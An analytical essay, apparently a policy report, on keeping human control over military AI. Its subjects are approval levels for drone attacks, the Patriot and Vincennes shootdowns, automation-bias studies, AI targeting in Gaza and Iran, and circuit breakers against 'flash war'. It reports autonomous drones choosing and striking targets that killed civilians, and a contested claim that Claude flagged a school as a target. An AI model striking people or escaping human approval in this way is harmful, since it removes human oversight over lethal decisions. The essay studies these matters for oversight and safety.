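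If the default is to abort, an unanswered request never leads to an attack. This suits the drones, because failing to hit a radar is usually tolerable, but it doesn't suit a ship under missile attack. The captain would have to authorise the response in advance, as with the Aegis doctrine statement. An enemy could also flood the brigade commander with requests by making a drone's inputs look unreliable.

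Putting the layer outside the model doesn't make it independent if both use the same data. If a drone's navigation system places it five kilometres south of its real position, the drone will wrongly report to the layer that there are no buildings nearby. The layer needs its own position source, or at least a way to detect when the drone's sources disagree. Oktenli reports no tests and doesn't specify how long a hold should last. Still, Oktenli's proposal is easier to build than Sahoo's, because it needs a map, a clock and a list of permissions, while Sahoo's score needs a reliable measure of what an agent has understood.

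### Decisions reserved to people

Nuclear use is at the top of all three rankings because it is irreversible, could kill millions and could start a general war. It is the clearest case for a level at which machines never have authority. Sahoo would prohibit AI agents from having any autonomy in nuclear decisions.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that it was the first time the two countries had said so, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

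The statement covers the decision but not the information that leads to it. A president with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's false warning of attack would formally control the decision, but the system's output would have done much to shape it. France and Britain extend human control more broadly, to all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes both statements and goes further, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that bar systems from starting a decision on nuclear use by themselves.

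The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but it isn't binding and the nuclear powers did not support it. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France and North Korea among those that voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons but have made no formal commitment to renounce one.

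A newer agreement covers more kinds of decision in vaguer terms. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who sets a search area and then stops supervising has still been involved in every attack that follows.

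A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack can still leave the decision to retaliate with people, either by giving launch authority to surviving officers or by putting weapons where a first strike can't reach them. The same fear is a reason to automate retaliation, but automation would add the risk that a sensor fault starts a nuclear war.

### Pressure to loosen the levels

Authority tends to move down to junior officers and machines when a unit is busy. Suppose the battery sends the brigade commander thirty requests in an afternoon and all turn out to be sound. It may then seem reasonable to let the battery commander approve them and, after another good week, to let the drones attack without approval. But thirty requests are too few to rule out rare errors. If one request in fifty were wrong, there would still be a 55 per cent chance that all thirty were sound (0.98³⁰).

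Expiry times counter this drift because the stricter level returns unless somebody renews the looser one. Renewal can also become a habit, so whoever renews should have to record a reason, and a headquarters that isn't under the same pressure should review how often renewals happen. A commander who is losing a battle can still loosen everything at once, but there will be a record of who did it.

Montgomery's destroyer example shows that a level can also be too strict. She argues that the US commitment to human judgment took shape mostly in peacetime and rests on outdated assumptions about how much time people will have to decide. This is a good argument for automatic defence against supersonic missiles, but it doesn't apply to the drones' attack on the radars, because the brigade chose when to begin and can usually wait a few minutes for an answer.

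### Permitted steps that add up

A check on each action can miss the combined effect of several actions. The planning program might move ten drones into the strip beside the airport, lower their altitude to save fuel and assign them all to the strongest signal in range. The scheme permits each step at level 1 or 2. Together, the steps put ten armed drones in front of the airport's radar without anyone having decided to put them there.

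Oktenli describes this danger well, with agents that string together hundreds of small decisions a minute, but the proposed layer mostly evaluates one action at a time. Tying authority to the target's importance would catch the final attack, at least if the layer has data showing that the radar belongs to an airport, but it wouldn't catch the smaller actions leading up to it.

Sahoo's irreversibility budget does add up scores across a sequence of commands. If each of a hundred commands scores 0.05, the total is 5 and the agent has to stop. Repositioning a drone uses some of the budget in Sahoo's hypothetical mission, so the build-up at the airport would count against it. But ten short moves may use too little of the budget to reach the limit, and a running total doesn't show where they lead. Sahoo also proposes requiring agents to show operators the sequence they plan and how much of the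 budget it will use. This is more useful here, because an officer who saw ten flight paths converging on an airport would probably ask why.

The scheme could also assign a level to the whole plan, based on the most serious thing it makes possible. A plan that brings armed drones within reach of the airport would then need the brigade commander's approval before the drones moved. This would produce more approval requests, some for harmless plans.

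### Approvers who approve everything

Requests for approval only help if the approver is willing and able to refuse. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the US government has argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgment, even with control over every part of the weapon (quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, 2020). In 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after its operator accepted the system's mistaken identification, even though, as Scharre notes, a human had to approve every engagement.

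Requiring a senior official's approval doesn't guarantee careful review either. Press reports from 2003 say that air commanders sent Rumsfeld more than fifty proposed strikes above the cut-off of 30 civilian deaths, and that he approved them all. That doesn't prove he approved them automatically, because commanders who know that a minister will read a request may send only the strongest cases. The rule could therefore have prevented strikes that never reached him.

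Armed forces could find out by testing the approvers. Sahoo proposes periodically sending agents small, harmless commands to check that they still obey. An exercise could test people in a similar way by mixing requests they should refuse with sound ones. An approver who catches only half of the bad requests has about a 3 per cent chance of catching all of five (0.5⁵). These tests should be limited to exercises, where a wrong approval can't release a weapon.

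Approvers also need information that the machine didn't supply. If the brigade commander sees only the drone's label, "air-defence radar, 96 per cent", the commander has no basis for questioning it. A map that shows the runway would provide a reason to refuse approval.

The brigade commander has time to consider only a limited number of level 4 requests. Any others have to count as refused, so the brigade will fail to attack some real missile batteries. It can add approvers of the same rank or send fewer drones near buildings, but rushing each decision would turn the approval back into a formality.

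## Can people intervene in time?

A ship's crew under missile attack can't add approvers or put off a request, because they must act before the missile arrives. A sea-skimming missile stays below the horizon until it is perhaps 25 kilometres from the ship's radar. At 300 metres a second, it arrives about 83 seconds later. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second that comes into view at 20 kilometres arrives in 20 seconds.

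The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose the ship has to hit the missile at least three kilometres away, and its interceptor needs four seconds to get there. The remaining steps are detection, understanding, decision and command. With plausible but invented times for each, the budget looks like this:

| Seconds | 300 m/s, seen at 25 km | 1,000 m/s, seen at 20 km |
|---|---|---|
| Time until impact | 83 | 20 |
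| Last three kilometres | −10 | −3 |
| Interceptor's flight | −4 | −4 |
| Detection: the radar confirms a track | −5 | −5 |
| Understanding: the crew works out what it is | −15 | −15 |
| Decision: an officer chooses | −10 | −10 |
| Command: the order reaches the launcher | −3 | −3 |
| Left over | 36 | −20 |

Against the slower missile, the crew has 36 seconds to question an odd reading or wait for a better one. Against the faster missile, the crew is 20 seconds short, because understanding and deciding take 25 seconds and the machines' work leaves only five. Detecting the missile earlier would close that gap, but a faster crew would not. If a patrol aircraft spots the faster missile at 100 kilometres, the crew has 60 seconds to spare.

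If an operator runs out of time to decide, the system's mode determines whether it fires. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the two modes of Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight if they realise within seconds that the launch was a mistake.

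### Two Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it on their display as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

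The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew had obeyed its rules of engagement. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause, and the board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring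 battery and could not see the wider air picture.

Training also mattered, because the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could not have investigated properly in a minute, but better evidence could have arrived in that time. Accounts differ on how much of the engagement was automatic. According to the ministry's summary, the crew launched the missile, while Hawley attributes both of the war's Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft to reliance on automatic mode.

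After the first shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died instantly. He was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004).

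The standby setting had worked as an off-switch, so cancelling it had the effect of an order to fire. Aegis ships avoid this by separating the readiness of the hardware from permission to use it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged the officer in hindsight, since the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush.

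The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's judgement the decision removed Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the decision would have caused.

### Fifty-nine minutes of boredom

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on the automatic mode. A specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that in his paper he had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for a review after the shootdowns, wanted to know how a crew stays alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of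 panic".

Hawley argues that people supervising an automated system mostly can't intervene in time. People who watch a machine work lose practice in doing the job themselves. They notice problems later than people who are actively in control, and take longer to step in. They also check less after a long run of successes. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if somebody is sitting at the console.

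Hawley would keep automation, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people approving each shot, and an operator who trusts the system too little can also do harm. He objects that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. He wants crews to expect errors and to train for longer on difficult cases instead of rote drills. The Army added cases like those of 2003 to its courses and began teaching trainees to question the system's labels. In 2017, however, Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in tests when events did not go as planned.

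### The Vincennes had minutes

Extra time doesn't guarantee a better decision. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards it. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but sailors told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The captain had full authority to hold fire but decided to shoot. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort the data without realising it.

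*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the case as "algorithm aversion", the rejection of sound automated advice. This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) attributes both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns to the way the armed forces buy and develop software. That explanation fits the Vincennes quite well. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive altitude readings during a gunfight.

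The crews that shot down the Tornado and the airliner both needed a quick way to check one piece of evidence against another. Telling them to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. Horowitz and Kahn attributed the advice to an AI or a human analyst, described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

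Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Reliance therefore seems to rise with a little knowledge of AI and fall with a lot. Other effects were smaller. Switching rose by about 3.5 percentage points in harder rounds and by 1.7 when the AI was described as extensively tested.

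These figures do not measure automation bias directly, because they include people who sensibly followed good advice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than chance, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgement.

The 2026 study by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin comes closer to the question. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting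 for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

This is encouraging, but at 8 per cent, about one in twelve wrong recommendations still changes a cadet's answer. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. But the survey made the advice right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the cadets were trusting a label, much as the Patriot crews did.

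The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably too high, because it appears to include people who were right the first time and had nothing to change. The study counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the 516 trials it reports are close to the total for all easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524).

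The test took a median of 12 minutes and involved no danger or fatigue. It also could not detect errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. These errors matter most when someone is monitoring an automatic weapon. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. People might therefore scrutinize an accurate targeting system less than the unreliable one in the experiment.

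### Drones without pilots in Ukraine

In Ukraine, pilots usually steer attack drones by radio or through a fibre-optic cable. Jamming can cut the radio link, often just before impact. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) describes the common remedy, known as "last mile" AI, in which a pilot selects the target and software completes the attack. If the pilot loses contact 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, nobody can call it off for the last 20 seconds. Pilots have also become prime targets, which gives both armies another reason to do without them.

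On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station and that it would then have chosen its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. They said that an unencrypted module held both terrain images for navigation and code showing what the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

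Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the *New York Times*'s photographs were its Jetson Orin modules, but they came from two other drones, and the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering, though a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The stronger claim, that the drone could select targets, is plausible, but it depends on what officials from Ukraine, one side in the war, say they found in the code.

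The drone also hit a wall on its way to the tanks and never reached them, so the deaths may reflect poor navigation rather than a poor choice of target. People had already made the worst decision in the attack when they sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

An earlier case is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* relays a Ukrainian drone maker's account of a 2024 test in which ten quadcopters flew to the front and attacked whatever they found in a set area. Operators checked afterwards with piloted drones and concluded that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has said Ukrainian forces are testing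 systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

### Reviewing targets in Gaza and Iran

Israel's Lavender system searched data on people in Gaza and marked suspected members of armed groups as possible targets. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted unnamed intelligence officers as saying that they often spent about 20 seconds on a marked person, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israel Defense Forces replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

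Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect", citing a later *Washington Post* investigation. They attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The two explanations call for different remedies, either more time for each target or a stricter confidence threshold. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey's figure that only about 90 per cent of the people and places the systems identified were legitimate targets. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 180 targets an hour. If 10 per cent were wrong, 18 of them would be errors, and a check of the person's sex would catch only the errors where that person was a woman.

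In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces attacked up to 1,000 targets a day, according to a security expert in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). They used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that the system brought information to senior commanders within minutes, rather than the hours or days it used to take.

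The number of targets doesn't show how carefully people reviewed them. Before the war, an American corps ran its targeting with Maven and twenty people. If twenty reviewers each worked 12 hours a day and one of them checked each target, they could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 daily targets. If each target needed three reviewers, each reviewer would have less than five minutes for it. Records of how long approvers took and how often they refused would be better evidence of careful review than the daily total.

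Küsters and Conradie acknowledge that people in both armed forces have formal authority to approve or veto every target the AI generates, but argue that haste, trust in machines and weak accountability make this authority nominal. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC says in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) that people trust automated systems more when they are tired, stressed and under pressure to deliver, as most soldiers are in a war.

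The evidence is stronger for Gaza than for Iran. Küsters and Conradie also write that it is "increasingly certain" that Anthropic's language model Claude, used within Maven, identified an Iranian elementary school as a target, but this is unproven. The two sources they cite are a newsletter and a *Guardian* article whose headline suggests that AI wrongly "got the blame". Iranian media reported that the strike on the school, on the first day of the war, killed 175 people.

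### Deciding before activation

If people can't properly supervise a weapon while it is running, they could exercise control beforehand. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, and that testing, training and good design protect people better. It gives the example of an F/A-18 launching from a carrier's catapult. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft but keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the right angle more reliably than even an elite pilot.

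But catapult launches are very similar to one another, and no enemy is trying to fool the computer. The Tornado is a closer test. Most of the eight factors the inquiry identified were in place before the aircraft appeared on the radar, including the recognition criteria, the rules, the training, the missing codes and the flight routes. Better decisions at that stage would have saved the crew. The people who made those decisions had far more than a minute and still got them wrong, so moving control earlier helps only if somebody uses the extra time to look for mistakes.

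Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once jamming has cut a drone off, only what its operators did before launch can count towards their liability. They chose a category of target but never saw the particular object the drone struck, and they may be unable to establish afterwards what its sensors detected. A court that looks for intent behind a specific attack may find nobody to convict. This is a serious gap in criminal law, but a commander who expects to lose contact can still be held accountable for the decision to launch and for the limits set beforehand.

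Whether people supervise an attack live or set its conditions beforehand should depend on who sets the deadline. A captain with five seconds to respond to an incoming missile has to rely on conditions loaded beforehand, as Aegis crews do. But nobody in Gaza or Zaporizhzhia had to attack a home or a petrol station within seconds. In attacks like those, the time allowed for review is a policy choice, and commanders who say that people are too slow have usually chosen the short deadline themselves.

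Situations like the Tornado's, with about a minute available, fall between these cases. A rule could tell the crew to hold fire until the last moment at which an interceptor would still work, unless they have already confirmed the threat. Against the slower missile in the table, that would give the crew 36 more seconds to gather evidence, but they might lose the chance of a second shot if the first one missed.

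### Fear of a faster opponent

A navy may accept all of this and still abandon the human pause because it fears that its rival already has. Suppose two hostile warships are watching each other, and one captain sees signs that the other ship may be about to fire. Shooting by mistake would do 30 units of harm, since it might start a war. Being hit first would do 10 units if the ship could survive and fire back. If p is the probability that the other ship fires during the pause, waiting is better as long as 10p is less than 30(1 − p), or p is below 75 per cent. If the first hit would destroy the whole squadron and do 90 units of harm, waiting is better only when p is below 25 per cent.

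Suppose one navy lets its ships fire automatically. The other navy's captain then has to assume a higher p and has more reason to do the same, which raises p for the first navy. This can happen even if neither side wants a war and both are wrong about each other. Outsiders can't see a pause that exists only as a software setting or a standing order, so a rumour that the enemy has dropped it may be enough to start the cycle. Agrawal and colleagues' undersea-cable example has a similar logic.

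Küsters and Conradie conclude that unilateral restraint puts a country at a disadvantage that the benefits don't justify, unless other countries make verifiable commitments. That may hold for ships with seconds of warning, but it is too broad as a general rule. Both aircraft that Patriot shot down were friendly, and a pause before firing that protects friendly pilots is worthwhile whatever the enemy does.

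A navy can also make the pause safer without its rival's agreement. Spreading its ships out makes the first hit less damaging, and patrol aircraft that detect missiles earlier give the captain more time. In the example, if the harm of being hit first falls from 90 to 10, a captain can wait even when an attack seems more likely than not.

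## Do stock-market circuit breakers offer a model?

If people are too slow to stop a fight between machines, and neither side dares to pause first, an automatic rule might stop both. Stock exchanges already have such rules, called circuit breakers, which halt trading when a measured quantity, such as the fall in a share index, crosses a threshold. US exchanges adopted their first one in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost 22.6 per cent in a day. Proposals for a military version usually start from a crash in 2010, which did not trigger the main circuit breaker.

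### Thirteen minutes in May

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment fund started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated what followed, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* describes a feedback loop. The fund's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although much of the new volume was the same contracts changing hands again. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded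 more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

The Dow fell about 9 per cent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Share trading continued because a market-wide halt required a fall of 10 per cent, according to a New York Stock Exchange filing in the Federal Register (2021). A much smaller circuit breaker at the Chicago exchange that trades E-minis paused the contract for five seconds after a sudden 5 per cent drop, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped by interrupting trading programs.

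Some individual shares fell further than the index. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from nearly $40 to one cent and recovered within seconds, according to IT Brew. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 p.m.

### Knight Capital couldn't stop its own software

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers, and nobody checked. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped this function when it had traded enough shares to fill a customer's order, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the old code.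 When the market opened, 212 customer orders set off four million trades in 45 minutes.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen did not display it. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of $6.65 billion. If these had grown at an even pace over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second (2 ÷ 6,650 × 2,700 seconds ≈ 0.8).

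The staff then made the problem worse by leaving the program trading while they looked for the cause. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began to run the old function too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A drone battery needs the same guidance, because an officer who suspects a software fault will be tempted to diagnose it while the drones are still attacking. One of the battery's possible stop orders is to return to earlier software, the same step that spread the fault at Knight.

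A market-wide breaker would have been little use here. Knight was buying 80 stocks and selling 74 others, so its errors partly cancelled out in any index. Knight needed its own breaker. It had one for some strategies of a single trading group, but not for the program that failed.

### What halts a market today

*Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the SEC's guide for investors, describes two current mechanisms. One, the market-wide breaker, has three thresholds: falls in the S&P 500 of 7, 13 and 20 per cent from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes at or after 3:25 p.m., when the market is about to close. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

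The other mechanism covers single shares, keeping trades within a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $100 and the band is 5 per cent, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes while the rest of the market stays open. Cheaper and less widely traded shares have wider bands. Such a band would have prevented Accenture's one-cent trades.

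The bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. This gap matters more now because NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, is due to start trading 23 hours a day on 6 December 2026. Regulators have been approving temporary protections for the night sessions, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026).

### Do the halts calm anyone?

The market-wide breaker first tripped in October 1997, after the Dow had fallen by only 4.5 per cent. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes the index had reached the next threshold, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges and regulators decided that the thresholds had been too low, and that setting them so close together might have encouraged people to sell. They raised the first threshold to 10 per cent, which the crash of 2010 did not quite reach, and later lowered it to 7 per cent.

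China made a similar mistake in January 2016. Its breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies moved by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 7 per cent (BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, 2016). It tripped on two of its first four trading days, and the second time, the market closed less than half an hour after it opened. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening and conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect" (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts made the market slower to reach a new price and more volatile. Researchers disagree about whether the halts also made people rush to sell.

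Nobody can sell during a halt, so an investor who expects one and fears worse news has good reason to rush to sell beforehand. That pushes the price closer to the threshold, which makes the halt more likely and gives other investors a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive it from a mathematical model and compare the model with E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market fell towards the threshold, prices swung more widely, further falls became more likely and trading increased. The model predicts these changes, but bad news alone can also cause them, so the data don't show how much of the turmoil the breaker caused.

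The best test so far came at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the 7 per cent breaker tripped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers studied the halts, and the New York Stock Exchange adopted its conclusions in a Federal Register filing. All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading on time. After each halt, every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the scheduled restart, and prices then swung less. The group found no evidence of a magnet effect. The index kept falling after each halt, and its fall reached 12.2 per cent on 16 March, but it never hit the next threshold of 13 per cent.

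This shows that the mechanism works. It is weaker evidence that the halts calmed anyone, because we can't know what would have happened without them, and the exchanges were judging their own rules. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without halts. There are also too few cases to settle whether the magnet effect occurred. The index fell by 6 per cent on five days that month and reached 7 per cent on four of them, which could reflect a magnet effect or just a very bad month.

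Chen recommends wider thresholds for more volatile markets, and breakers triggered by direct signs of disorder as well as by falling prices. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly finds, in theory, that basing a halt on how volatile prices are, rather than on how far they have fallen, weakens the magnet effect.

### From flash crash to flash war

The comparison with war dates back to at least April 2015, when governments were meeting in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* warned that month that interacting weapons could start a "flash war". One of its examples was a textbook on fly genetics that two booksellers' programs priced in response to each other. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the rival's, and the rival's program set its price at 0.9983 times the first seller's. Each full round multiplied the price by about 1.268,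 and the book eventually cost $23.6 million even though both programs worked as their owners intended. From a starting price of $100, that would take about 52 rounds.

A Defense One essay applied the same logic to cyber defences that automatically hit back at an attacker's network. If two countries have them, a single attempt at spying could set off a chain of retaliation, and each round might spread to more networks. The essay proposed a "human circuit breaker", a person in the loop who can shut an operation down. But it acknowledged that if one country's operators notice what is happening and stop, the other's systems may keep attacking, so whoever stops first is exposed. A human breaker also depends on human reaction times, and the Tornado shootdown showed how little a crew can check in a minute.

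Paul Scharre took up the phrase "flash war" in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), observing that regulators had installed circuit breakers in markets but that battlefields had none. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that there was "no good way" to do the same in warfare. He liked the idea of a speed limit on war but did not know how anyone could impose one.

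The most detailed proposal is in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton. It proposes a treaty that would require a circuit breaker in every military AI system. It suggests measuring escalation by the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If this measure rose too fast, all autonomous weapons and all AI systems that advise commanders would pause or reduce offensive action. Sensors would stay on so that commanders could see what was happening.

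The three authors admit that war has no central authority to trip the breaker, and that an aggressor might take what it wants while staying below the threshold. They propose including subtler forms of aggression in the measure and letting defenders respond in proportion, and they accept that defenders might suffer short-term defeats. Few governments would accept that risk. The measure is also a problem because two armies would each estimate the number of combatants from their own secret intelligence, whereas everyone in a stock market sees the same index. It is also unclear how many extra soldiers should count as much as one new front.

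Sahoo's Control Quality Score and Oktenli's gate between the model and the weapon are later designs that don't need the enemy's consent, because both restrict one side's own systems when something looks wrong.

### A breaker for fifty drones

A military breaker needs the same four parts as the one in New York. For the battery with fifty single-use drones, they might look like this:

| Part | US market-wide breaker | The battery's breaker |
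|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Fall in the S&P 500 since the last close | Attacks started in a ten-minute period |
| Threshold | 7, 13 or 20 per cent | Eight attacks |
| Action on tripping | All share trading stops | No new attacks, and drones in a dive break off if they can; searching continues |
| Reset | Automatic after 15 minutes, or the next trading day | The brigade commander, after a check of the attacks so far |

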